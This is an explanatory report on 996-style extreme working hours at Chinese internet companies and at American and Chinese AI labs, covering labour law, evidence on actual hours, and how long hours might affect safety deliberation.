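# Extreme working hours at AI startups and Chinese labs, and their effect on deliberation

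## What is a 996 schedule, and is it legal?

A 996 schedule runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. The name comes from Chinese internet companies, many of which adopted the schedule in the 2010s. By 2025, some American AI startups were asking for similar hours. Working hours at AI companies have become part of an argument about safety because these companies decide how to test their models, when to release them and which dangers to take seriously. The worry is that people who work this much have little time left to think about what they are building.

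### The arithmetic of 72 hours

Someone who works 996, or 72 hours a week, and sleeps eight hours a night has 40 waking hours left each week, compared with 72 for someone with a 40-hour job. Sixteen of the 40 hours fall on Sunday, which leaves four hours on each working day for travel, food, washing, family and any reading or conversation unrelated to the job. An hour's commute each way takes half of that.

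| Schedule | Hours at work per week | Waking hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 40-hour week | 40 | 72 |
| 995 (five days) | 60 | 52 |
| "Big and small weeks" (six days, then five) | 66 on average | 46 |
| 996 | 72 | 40 |
| 997 (seven days) | 84 | 28 |

A 007 schedule means working from midnight to midnight, seven days a week. The term is mostly a bitter joke, though some people use it for jobs where they must respond at any hour. The hours in the table are time on the premises. Meal breaks reduce the actual working time, and messages after 9 p.m. add to it. Anyone who wants more free time than this has to take it from sleep, and sleeping two hours less a night adds 14 waking hours a week.

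### From Huawei to 996.ICU

It is not known which company started the 996 schedule. In *The Striving Trap*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Bao (2022) credits the telecoms maker Huawei, which supposedly put its software engineers on the schedule in 2010. The evidence is thin, consisting of a thread on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and other early traces online. There is better evidence from 2016, when an employee of the classified-advertising site 58.com posted anonymously that the company had announced a 996 week by email with no promise of extra pay. The company replied that it encouraged the schedule but did not force anyone to follow it. The retailer JD.com responded similarly to its own staff's complaints in 2019.

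In March 2019, a group of programmers created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The name means that people who work 996 will end up in intensive care. The programmers first intended the page to list companies that used the schedule. Within two weeks it had 200,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and supporters had written a software licence that barred 996 companies from using the code it covered. Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies blocked the page in their web browsers.

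Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, defended the schedule as a "huge blessing" and argued that nobody reaches the success they want without extra effort and time. Richard Liu of JD.com denied forcing anyone into 996 but thought everyone should want to push themselves to the limit. Both men presented the hours as a choice. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, disagreed, writing that one can praise hard work without imposing 996.

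Anger rose again after December 2020, when a 23-year-old employee of the shopping platform Pinduoduo collapsed on the way home from work and died. Bao notes that there was no direct evidence linking her death to her working conditions. People were enraged by a post that stayed up for half an hour on the company's official Zhihu account, to the effect that everyone at the bottom of society trades life for money.

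Programmers got the attention, but people in other jobs work most of the very long weeks in China. Ouyang (2026), in *Overwork Without Premium*, analysed eleven waves of a national survey, covering 36,282 non-farm workers between 2006 and 2023, and found overwork concentrated among manual, service and self-employed workers. People who overworked put in two-thirds more hours than comparable workers and earned no more over the year. Well-paid engineers at AI companies are an untypical part of this group.

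### Chinese working-time law

Chinese law ruled out 996 for most employees about 25 years before the GitHub protest. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (1994) limits work to eight hours a day and an average of 44 hours a week. A separate regulation cut the standard week to 40 hours in 1995, the figure given in Simmons & Simmons' *Working time in the People's Republic of China* (2018) and other practical guides. Employers must give at least one day off a week. They may add overtime after consulting the trade union and the workers, normally one hour a day and at most three, and no more than 36 hours a month outside emergencies. They must pay 150% of normal pay for overtime on a working day, 200% on a rest day if they give no time off in lieu, and 300% on a public holiday.

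Compared with a 40-hour week, 996 adds 20 hours of overtime from Monday to Friday and 12 on Saturday. That is 32 hours a week, or about 139 a month, nearly four times the cap. Even if the company subtracts two hours a day for meals and argues that Saturdays fall outside the cap, the weekday overtime alone comes to about 43 hours a month, which is still over the cap. At the legal overtime rates, a worker is owed 94 hours' pay for a 996 week (40 for the standard week, 30 for the weekday overtime and 24 for Saturday), more than double the basic wage.

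The 36-hour cap applies whatever companies pay, and Article 43 forbids them to exceed it. Bao is therefore too kind to companies in describing a "trick" that keeps 996 technically within the law, in which they pay something extra but calculate it on the wrong wage base.

Employers have one lawful way around the standard week. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Working hours* (2023) explains that the authorities can approve irregular hours, or hours averaged over a longer period, when the nature of the work does not fit the standard week. These arrangements are usually for senior staff. Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市劳动人事争议仲裁典型案例* (2022), a list of labour arbitration cases, includes a model ruling that a company owes no overtime pay to senior managers on irregular hours.

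### The cases of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, the Supreme People's Court and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published ten cases about overtime. According to the South China Morning Post, the case that made headlines involved a courier firm that had written 996 into its rules and fired a worker who refused to comply. An arbitration commission found the schedule unlawful and ordered the firm to pay 8,000 yuan, then about $1,234. In another case, an employee won overtime pay despite having signed it away. The cases also established that workers have one year from the end of the job to sue, according to L&E Global (2021), an alliance of employment law firms.

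Much of the press has since treated the ruling as a ban. China's state-run Global Times did so at once in *'996' working schedule banned for violating the law in latest joint guideline* (2021). Nolan's *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" model* (2025) repeated the idea, and Quartz misdated the ruling to 2022.

No new prohibition took effect in 2021. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021), a post on a specialist law blog, explains that "typical cases" are edited summaries of disputes that lower courts and arbitrators consult but need not follow. These ten applied the existing Labour Law, which was last revised in December 2018, according to China Justice Observer. McGregor (2021), in *The end of '996'?*, more accurately remarked that tech workers at least had a clearer legal claim against unpaid overtime. For most employees,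 996 was already illegal before the announcement, and companies that kept it afterwards faced the same rules and penalties.

Those penalties are small, which partly explains why the practice survived. China's 2004 labour-inspection regulation sets the fine for exceeding the legal hours at 100 to 500 yuan per affected worker. Enforcement otherwise depends on individuals bringing claims, often after they have left their jobs. Employers have also adapted. 田 (2026), in *中国人每周平均工作时间又降了，但原因并不单纯*, for the Chinese business newspaper *Economic Observer*, interviewed Dong Baohua, a legal scholar who helped draft the Labour Law. Dong says companies now avoid ordering overtime because orders lead to arbitration. Instead, they expect quick responses, and staff stay late of their own accord. Arbitrators usually don't count these "voluntary" hours, and the people who work them seldom complain.

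### The campaign against involution

Political pressure has grown since July 2024, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for an end to "involution" (*neijuan*), competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. The government's March 2025 work report turned this into a campaign, which mainly targets price wars between companies but has also affected working hours. The social app Xiaohongshu dropped its big and small weeks, the drone maker DJI started sending staff home, and the appliance maker Midea banned meetings after hours. Dong told 田 that courts had become stricter about overtime pay and that labour officials were punishing arrears more heavily.

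Average hours did fall after rising for nine years in a row until 2025. Employees of urban enterprises averaged 48 to 48.3 hours a week in the first five months of 2026, down from 48.7 or more in most months of 2023 and 2024. Several of the experts 田 interviewed credit the slowing economy more than the campaign, because companies with fewer orders cut overtime before staff. In a survey the recruitment site Zhaopin published in November 2025, 8.4% of companies made employees leave on time, while 9.8% of employees still worked more than twelve hours a day.

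The court decisions of 2026 are mostly about pay. In June, Beijing's No. 2 Intermediate People's Court rejected a claim by a hotel's former front-desk supervisor, who had received a fixed monthly sum as "prepaid overtime". According to 光明网's *“预付加班费”能抵销加班费吗？* (2026), the court accepted the arrangement because the total did not fall below the legal rate. The same month, *“隐形加班”怎么算？* (2026), from the trade-union news site 中工网, publicised a ruling more useful to office workers, that answering work messages at home counts as overtime if it involves real work, even without the employer's approval. On 27 November the Supreme People's Court released a new set of labour cases. *严厉打击恶意欠薪行为 最高法发布典型案例* (齐 and 孙, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes six of them, all about unpaid wages, including those of 271 workers at a technology company.

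Enforcement of this kind makes long hours more expensive but may not shorten them. The added expense may matter to a courier firm, but an AI company with ample funding and highly paid engineers can absorb it.

### American and European law

In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets no limit on adults' weekly hours. It requires time and a half after 40 hours, but exempts salaried executives, administrators and professionals above a modest pay threshold, and has a specific exemption for programmers and software engineers. California's overtime rules are otherwise stricter, but they also exempt many software engineers. An exempt engineer on $150,000 a year earns the same for 72 hours a week as for 40, so the hourly rate falls from about $72 to $40. When the New York startup Rilla advertised jobs at about 70 hours a week, as Nolan reported, it broke no federal limit on hours.

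The European Union's Working Time Directive caps the average week at 48 hours, including overtime, normally measured over four months. It also requires 11 hours of rest between working days and a full day off each week. A 996 schedule meets both rest requirements, since the gap from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. lasts 12 hours and Sunday is free. It breaks only the 48-hour cap, which member states may let individual workers agree to exceed. A few, including Malta and Cyprus, allow this in any job. Britain kept its opt-out after leaving the EU, so a programmer in London could lawfully agree to work 996, though the employer may not punish one who refuses. Managers and others who set their own hours can be exempt from the cap.

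### How long hours might reduce deliberation

Deliberation means weighing whether and how to do something, including its risks, with time to hear objections and change course. For example, a team might test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour (a safety evaluation) but read the results the night before a launch it cannot postpone. That team has considered the risk but has not deliberated, because it has no time to change course.

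Long hours could harm deliberation at the hiring stage, before anyone is tired, because some kinds of applicant accept a 72-hour week and others refuse it. If the people who accept it also tend to share a view of the company's mission, objections may never come up, even if the schedule leaves plenty of time for them.

Tiredness is a separate problem that would affect anyone's judgement, whatever their views, because people on a 996 schedule can easily give up sleep to make time for the rest of their lives. The question is whether sleep restriction, meaning too little sleep night after night, makes people worse at noticing a problem or revising a plan.

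Long hours can also leave even well-rested people short of time. Wang, in *超时工作的社会性后果*, found in Chinese survey data from 2013 that people who overworked had less time for social participation and gave less attention to problems beyond their own lives, with no clear difference between social classes. A single year's survey can't show which came first, since people with few interests outside work may choose long hours. Inside a company, long hours could instead leave more time for deliberation, because a team working 72 hours a week has 32 more hours than one working 40 to read test results and argue about them. Whether the team uses the hours that way depends on time pressure, meaning less time than the task seems to need, which a company can create on either schedule by moving the release date forward.

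Each explanation predicts a different result if a company cuts its hours. Tired people should recover fairly soon. A team chosen because its members agree would keep agreeing, and a team with a fixed release date would have even less time to think.

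## How long do people at American AI companies work?

Salaried engineers rarely fill in timesheets, so outsiders have to estimate hours at American AI companies from meals charged to company cards, interviews with employees and public statements by their bosses. This evidence suggests that some startup employees and some sought-after researchers at the largest labs work 70 hours or more a week, and longer before a release. It is much less clear how many people work these hours.

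### Saturday dinners in San Francisco

The best evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports comes from the corporate card company Ramp. In *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays*, its lead economist, Kharazian (2025), calculated what share of restaurant, delivery and takeaway purchases by employees of San Francisco businesses fell in each hour of the week. From about noon to midnight on Saturdays, the share was clearly higher in January to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. In other hours the differences were small and often negative. Kharazian found no similar Saturday increase in earlier years.

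Kharazian used shares rather than totals because Ramp's card business keeps growing. Suppose San Francisco companies on Ramp bought 1,000 meals a week in 2024, 50 of them on Saturday afternoons and evenings. If Ramp doubled its customers by 2025 and nobody's habits changed, they would buy 2,000 meals a week, 100 of them in those hours. The Saturday total would double, but its share would still be 5%. A rise to 7%, or 140 of the 2,000 meals, would suggest that people had changed their habits.

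Shares can also mislead because they add up to 100%, so a rise on Saturday means a fall on at least one other day. This may account for some of the negative differences on other days. If companies cut their weekday meals from 950 to 750 and kept Saturday's at 50, Saturday's share would rise from 5% to 6.25% without anyone working an extra hour. Ramp's customers also change from year to year. If the newcomers of 2025 were mostly young startups that had always worked Saturdays, the share would rise even though no company had changed its schedule.

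When Kharazian ran the same comparison in New York, the Saturday rise was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than a day at the office. A general change in how companies use their cards should have shown up in both cities.

Even if people in San Francisco are working more Saturdays, meal receipts show little about how many hours they work. An engineer who came in at 9 a.m. and one who came in at 6 p.m. may both order dinner at seven. Some companies may simply have started paying for meals that their Saturday workers used to buy themselves. Kharazian later estimated on a KQED radio programme, *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, that the city had "maybe" 40,000 to 60,000 new weekend workers. The published article contains no such estimate, and calculating one from meal orders requires assumptions about how many people share an order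 and how typical Ramp's customers are.

The data also can't establish that AI companies caused the change. The Saturday rise appeared across many sectors, and Kharazian argued that it would have appeared in fewer if only a handful of AI startups feeding their teams were responsible. Ramp's customers, whatever their industry, tend to adopt technology quickly, so the finding is best read as describing that kind of San Francisco business up to August 2025.

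Weekend work may be growing elsewhere too. ActivTrak sells software that monitors what employees do on their computers. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), which covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies, put productive time on Saturdays at 4 hours 37 minutes, up 46% from 3 hours 10 minutes. These seem to be averages over only the people who did some work on a Saturday, so they don't show whether more people worked Saturdays. The average workday in the same data fell slightly, from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025.

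### What employees have told reporters

Unlike Ramp, reporters can ask people directly about their hours, but they reach far fewer people. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, *Wall Street Journal*, 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. A 100-hour week is more than 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Someone who works those hours and sleeps eight hours a night has 12 waking hours a week left for everything else, compared with 40 on a 996 schedule.

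Other outlets disagreed about how many people work these hours. Axios' *Overwork is so back* described a small circle of very in-demand experts, some of them earning seven figures. PYMNTS's headline, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, made a broader claim than the *Journal*'s reporting, which was about top researchers and executives, so Axios is closer to the original. Insiders joke about a "0-0-2" schedule, midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at weekends, but the joke is evidence only of the mood.

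TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* (August 2026) summarises BBC interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. One former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described sprints before releases that last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

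The former OpenAI employee now works at an AI startup, for 50 to 60 hours a week outside sprints. Those hours are shorter than they were at OpenAI, although startups have a reputation for more extreme hours. This is a single case, but the employee has done both jobs. The hours at OpenAI were also uneven. People went in on a Saturday or Sunday "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken", and the employee remembered regular "crisis meetings".

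Interviewees from Meta and Google talked more about unpredictable work than about total weekly hours. Meta employees who had been moved to AI teams described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they were doing nothing. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, said the company had moved computing resources to AI projects, causing failures in other teams' systems that engineers had to repair through the night.

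These accounts all come from people who agreed to talk. Someone who works 45 hours a week is less likely to be featured in a story, and someone who quit over the hours has a reason to remember the worst of them. But the *Journal* and the BBC, reporting ten months apart, arrived at similar figures for the top of the range, so it is hard to dismiss 90-hour weeks as one person's exaggeration. The similar figures don't show that such weeks are typical, and nobody has published a figure for the median employee of OpenAI or Anthropic.

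### What bosses ask for

Bosses' statements show how long a company wants its staff to work, which may differ from how long they do work. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff in the company's AI unit that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". Presumably he thought that some of them were working less. His recommendation is lower than most of the other figures cited.

*The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025), a newsletter for software engineers, collected examples from startups. Cognition, which makes the AI programming tool Devin, expects more than 80 hours a week. After it took over its rival Windsurf, its chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote that the staff were routinely in the office through the weekend and that many of them "literally live where we work". Because many staff live at work, it is hard to know what the 80 hours include. The founder of Icon, which makes advertisements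 with AI, asked why anyone would work six days when they could work seven. Replit's chief executive posted photographs of the whole team in the office at midnight, and CodeRabbit was shipping software at 2:30 one morning. Photographs like Replit's show only one night, and people tend to take them just before a launch, so they may not reflect typical hours.

Orosz concluded that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm across AI startups. That conclusion is based on a list of seven companies, including Google, and founders whose staff work shorter hours have no reason to announce it. Lora Kelley, who wrote about the trend for the *New York Times*, told KQED that some of it was posturing by young founders who want to look serious to investors and make recruits think they are joining something important. By October 2026, bosses had also become blunter with applicants, according to Hindustan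 Times' *The Silicon Valley job that demands three years of 24/7 hustle* (2026).

Spending is better evidence than a post, because a company loses the money if staff don't turn up. According to Stan (2026, *Rilla pays $1.7M a year in rent for 72-hour-week staff*), the New York startup Rilla, whose advertisements asked for about 70 hours a week, now spends $1.7 million a year on housing stipends so that staff can live near the office and work 72-hour weeks. Axios reported that Sonatic offered free housing and a dating service subscription with a job that required people on site seven days a week. Its chief executive, then 21, did not want employees to have to worry about finding a home or a date.

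| Who | Hours a week | Kind of week | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top researchers and executives at the biggest labs | 80 to 100 | "Regularly" | Interviews (Olson and Bobrowsky) |
| A former OpenAI technical employee | At least 70 | Most weeks | One interview (TechSpot) |
| Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | More than 90 | Sprints | Interviews (TechSpot) |
| Google's AI unit | 60 | Ordinary | Founder's advice (Orosz) |
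| Cognition | More than 80 | Ordinary | Company's stated expectation (Orosz) |
| Rilla | 72 | Ordinary | Company policy, with housing money (Stan) |
| An unnamed AI startup | 50 to 60 | Outside sprints | One interview (TechSpot) |

Ordinary weeks in the table range from 50 to 100 hours, so an average across companies means little. Sprints are a worse guide to a year's work than ordinary weeks. Someone who works 60 hours a week for 44 weeks and 90 hours a week for eight averages about 65, well below the 90 that makes the headlines.

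### Why reported hours run high

Most of these numbers come from people describing their own or their colleagues' hours, and people are not very good at this. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared survey answers with time diaries. In an ordinary survey, people have a few seconds to say how many hours they usually work. In a time diary, they go through a particular day activity by activity, and the entries have to fit into 24 hours. In American data from 2003 to 2007 and two Belgian studies with week-long diaries, the survey answers were generally 5 to 10% higher than the diaries, and the gap grew as people reported longer hours.

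They suggest several reasons. Adding up a week from memory is difficult, especially for people without a fixed schedule. Some people count lunch and the commute, or forget to subtract an afternoon spent looking after a sick child. Others give a higher number because a low one sounds lazy. People underestimate things that sound idle. They put their sleep at about seven hours a night when diaries show eight or more, and their free time at under 20 hours a week when diaries show at least 35. When researchers ask people to estimate everything they do, the total comes to more than the 168 hours in a week.

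In *Is the workweek really overestimated?* (2014), Frazis and Stewart, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found serious errors in Robinson and colleagues' main table. One set of its figures could be correct only if the sample contained a negative number of men. When Frazis and Stewart redid the analysis, the size of the overstatement depended on the question. Answers about "usual" hours were 2 to 3.7 hours a week higher than the hours in time diaries. Answers about hours actually worked last week, given after prompts about time off and overtime, were only 0.2 hours higher. Press reports use phrases such as "regularly" and "most weeks", which resemble the less reliable question about usual hours.

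Frazis and Stewart also found that the gap widens with reported hours, but they drew a narrower conclusion from it. If 80 engineers work 60 hours a week, 20 work 80, and one in ten of each group adds 20 hours when asked, then eight of the first group claim 80 hours and two of the second claim 100. The 26 people who claim 80 hours actually average about 74, because eight of them work 60. Everyone who claims 60 does work 60. The overstatement therefore rises with the number claimed, even though people who really work 80 hours exaggerate no more than the others.

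This matters for the AI labs because reporters look for the longest hours, and exaggerators are concentrated among the people who claim them. The Dish's *Imaginary Overtime* (2012) relayed one reading of the 2011 study, that people who think they work more than 60 hours a week typically overestimate by ten or more. By that rule, a claim of 90 hours means 80 or fewer, and a claim of 70 means 60 or fewer. The rule is rough and comes from the general working population. Inflation may well be worse in a part of San Francisco where people admire a 72-hour week. Still, subtracting ten hours from a 90-hour sprint leaves 80, more than the 72 hours of a 996 week.

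Estimates of working hours also depend on what counts as work. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told the *Journal* that he no longer had time for social media and got a comparable pleasure from reading colleagues' theories and experiments on the company's chat channels. An hour of that reading on a Sunday evening could be counted as work or leisure. It may even be more valuable than other hours as time to think.

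### The reasons people give

Founders most often justify long hours by saying that their window of opportunity is closing. Many people in the industry expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive soon and then improve itself, allowing whoever has it first to dominate. Orosz doesn't believe this but thinks it drives many founders. A version of the argument that doesn't depend on AGI is that competitors can quickly catch up with a startup. In 2024 the startup Magic claimed a model that could take in 100 million tokens (pieces of words) at once, about 1,000 times what mainstream models could handle. A year later Google and Anthropic had cut the lead to between 50 and 100 times, and Magic still had no public product.

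Investors add to the pressure. *This investor won't back startups unless staff are in the office* (Fore, 2026) reports that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software network SaaStr, wants six days a week in the office because he expects companies without it to fail. Orosz's examples offer little support for Lemkin's prediction. Cognition's Devin was among the least-mentioned AI tools in Orosz's 2025 newsletter survey, and Icon seemed to be turning into an ordinary advertising agency despite its seven-day weeks.

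Money is a simpler motive. Orosz argues that hardly anyone would work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than a 40-hour job pays, but that most people would do it for one to three years for $10 million. Google hired 40 people from Windsurf ten months after Windsurf launched its main product, and some of the engineers may have made that much. Several of the researchers in the *Journal*'s report had become multimillionaires but hadn't had time to spend the money.

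Some people also like the work. Batson called it "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now" and said the job fits 20 years of progress into two, according to PYMNTS. A retired programmer wrote to Orosz that her generation had done the same in the 1970s, and kept beer in the cooling system under the computer room floor. Carolyn Chen, a Berkeley professor who studies work and religion, told KQED that Silicon Valley has long treated work as a mission to change the world, with much the same devotion people once gave to a church.

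Not all of this is free choice. People may work 70 hours out of enthusiasm or fear, and the number of hours doesn't show which. Chen and Kelley both pointed to recent mass layoffs, which gave people a reason to look busy. The former OpenAI employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden dismissal. Employees at Meta spoke of being "drafted" onto AI projects, and one former employee thought the only way to refuse was to resign. According to TechSpot, Meta has reportedly softened the practice since.

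### Do AI tools lengthen the working day?

AI companies use their own products, which are supposed to save time, more than almost anyone. In 2026, OpenAI encouraged other companies to try a four-day week without cutting pay, but a former employee who spoke to the BBC never saw OpenAI try one itself.

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent eight months observing an American technology company of 200 people for a study with Aruna Ranganathan that included more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Counts, Ye described three ways in which AI tools made the work more intense. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They filled the gaps in their day by sending prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several jobs running at once, reviewing code while an AI agent worked in the background. Often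 nobody had asked them to do more. They enjoyed it at the time and described feeling stretched only when they looked back. This account shows in detail how extra work builds up, but it covers one company and doesn't measure the hours people worked.

In October 2026, ActivTrak published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), an analysis of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September. AI users' workdays lasted 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, compared with 7.6 for non-users, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). These figures include breaks, so they overstate the time spent working. The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since people with long days may be more eager to try the tools. The heaviest users did 18 minutes more work after hours than non-users, but after-hours work made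 up almost the same share of both groups' days.

ActivTrak's annual report compares 10,584 people before and after they started using AI. In the 180 days after they started, time spent on email rose by 104%, time on chat rose by 145%, and no kind of work shrank. Such large increases are hard to reconcile with ActivTrak's overall data, in which the working day was getting slightly shorter. Some of the people may have changed jobs or started using monitored software for more of their work, and there is no way to tell without a comparison group that did not adopt AI. Fortune (2026) read the report as evidence that employees give up time for deep thought to fit in routine tasks. The average uninterrupted session did get 9% shorter between 2023 and 2025, though ActivTrak acknowledges that AI may be doing some of the thinking that people once needed quiet for.

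By contrast, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), ActivTrak's own analysis of 120,620 people, found that the most advanced AI users, about 2% of the total, had workdays of 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes shorter than the tier below them. Both groups' days were shorter than the 7.6 hours ActivTrak later reported for people who used no AI, so the two analyses can't have measured the same thing in the same way.

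Polls are inconsistent too. In one commissioned by the time-tracking company Hubstaff, 46% of AI users were expected to handle more work after they started using AI, and 26% put the time they saved into extra tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). In another, for the video-call company Zoom, 76% of AI users reported saving at least half an hour a day, and Royle (2026) writes that most of them spend that time away from their desks.

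Even on the least favourable of these figures, the tools explain only a small part of the long weeks at AI companies. Ninety extra minutes a day adds seven and a half hours to a five-day week, less than a quarter of the 32-hour gap between a 40-hour week and 996. But the people in these surveys mostly work in ordinary offices, and the effect may be larger at frontier labs, where a researcher can leave a dozen agents running experiments overnight and will want to check the results in the morning or even at midnight.

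## How long do people at Chinese AI labs work?

Some people at Chinese AI labs probably work China's 72-hour "996" schedule, but the best evidence of such hours concerns the large internet companies and mostly dates from before the current AI boom. At DeepSeek, the young lab whose hours reporters have described in most detail, most staff apparently leave by 7 p.m. For comparison, employees of urban enterprises in China averaged about 48 hours a week in early 2026, according to official figures.

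### The large internet companies

According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, 996 emerged with China's digital economy in the mid-2000s, several years before it left clear traces online. Employees at a typical tech company clock in and out so that they can't "steal time" from their employer, and many submit weekly or daily reports. Managers set demanding numerical targets (key performance indicators, or KPIs) and rank employees against each other.

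Ranking employees against each other makes long hours hard to escape. If the bottom two people in a team of ten lose their bonus, one person who starts staying until 9 p.m. puts pressure on the other nine to stay too, even if the extra work is worth little. Soon everyone may be staying until 9 p.m., with the same two people at the bottom.

Jack Ma of Alibaba publicly defended the 996 schedule in 2019. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) names Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com as companies that have credited it with part of their rise. This is good evidence of what their bosses wanted, but weak evidence of how long the people who now train Alibaba's and Tencent's AI models work, since they are a small and highly paid group within both companies.

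ByteDance owns TikTok and makes Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. In 2021 it abandoned big and small weeks and set a timetable of 10 a.m. to 7 p.m., five days a week, which is 45 hours including meals. But LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a Chinese press report from about March 2026, puts ByteDance engineers at 70 to 80 hours a week, which would be 25 to 35 hours more than the official timetable. Such a gap is possible where staff stay late without being ordered to, which Dong Baohua described as common in China.

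LabIndex's estimate for ByteDance is shaky. It gives the same 70 to 80 hours for Google, OpenAI and xAI, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. Only a year earlier, Google's co-founder was recommending 60 hours to the company's AI staff. LabIndex also uses the range as a contrast to DeepSeek's short hours, so the writer had little reason to distinguish a company at 60 hours from one at 80. Many ByteDance engineers probably work well over 45 hours, but the estimate doesn't establish that 996 is normal there.

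### What visitors saw in spring 2026

In late April 2026, a group of writers and AI researchers, mostly American and British, began a nine-day tour of labs in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. One of them, Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, met people from Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's AI team, among others. He estimated that the tour covered about 85% of the leading labs.

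Xu got the impression that people were working very hard. Some conversations took place in hotel lobbies to fit around the visitors' travel and the researchers' "more hectic work schedule". One researcher with a fever felt obliged to look after the group for two days. Others were at work over a national holiday, and Xu thought they had "likely slept on cots" in a hallway there. Because the conversations were private, Xu didn't attribute these observations to particular labs, so the observations can't be used to rank Moonshot against MiniMax or Z.ai.

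Xu saw the cots but inferred that people slept on them overnight, so "likely" is an important qualifier. Another account of the tour also has "Sleeping Cots" in its subtitle. But many Chinese office workers keep a folding bed for a nap after lunch, so there could be cots in the hallway even if nobody stayed overnight. The visit may also have caused some of the holiday work. Xu thanked the labs for making time for the group "despite holidays", and the researcher with the fever was working as a host.

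Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American institute Ai2, was on the same tour. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he described students on the core teams who "dive in head first and dedicate their life" to improving the models. Another visitor, Afra Wang (2026), in *Mandate of AI*, wrote of researchers focused on the technology with "almost monastic intensity", a phrase Xu borrowed. These accounts describe how absorbed people were, which doesn't establish how many hours they worked.

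The tour also left little chance to count hours. Lambert stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus on the way from the airport, then visited Z.ai, Moonshot, Tsinghua University, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.ai within 36 hours. A visitor on that schedule mostly sees conference rooms. Finding out who is at a desk at 8 p.m. on a Saturday would take weeks, or a source willing to share building entry records.

Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the people at each lab were "doing their best to make a favorable impression" and that the visiting group generally met only a few of them. The *Beijing News* quoted an anonymous source who saw the tour as a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Wang found researchers at some labs easy and open and at others guarded.

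A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs gave a similar caution in a reply to Lambert on Interconnects. Lambert had written that Chinese labs felt like an ecosystem rather than battling tribes. The reader answered that the tribalism was real, though probably less dramatic than at some American labs, and that perhaps "people did not want to show it to a visitor". The reply doesn't mention working hours, but it is indirectly relevant because companies that feel threatened by their rivals have more reason to hurry.

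It is hard to know which way politeness would distort what hosts say about working hours. A host might hide a 72-hour week because it breaks Chinese law, or mention it as proof of commitment. The visitors heard about or noticed enough overtime to make it plausible that long weeks are common at some of these labs, but I would not give a figure.

Competition gives the labs a motive for long hours. Wang reports that almost every team admitted to being scared of Doubao. According to Lingua Sinica, companies were under pressure to ship AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as quickly as possible, and seemed to assume they should do as much as they could before regulators stepped in. LabIndex counts five new versions from Z.ai between early 2025 and March 2026, four from MiniMax and three from Moonshot, all aimed at agents or coding. If a team sprinted for four weeks before each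 release, five releases in 14 months would mean sprinting about a third of the time. How long these labs actually sprint, and for how many hours, is guesswork.

### Liang Wenfeng's account of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for making a strong model cheaply. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given no press interviews since. In July 2026, a transcript of a nearly four-hour talk leaked, and the Chinese press published it without confirmation from Liang or the company. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, identified the talk's theme as "restraint", an unusual one for a tech founder.

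Liang's remarks on working hours appeared in English at the start of August. Royle quoted him as saying "We generally don't work overtime", though the Chinese is closer to "we generally don't do much overtime". Liang added that the company had no KPIs and that nobody managed its researchers.

Liang seems to have been speaking to investors. He opened by welcoming them, and Sinocism (2026), which published a translation of the transcript, introduces it as a talk at an investor exchange. Royle and The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* instead reported that he was speaking to staff, and The Next Web distinguished the talk from an investor meeting.

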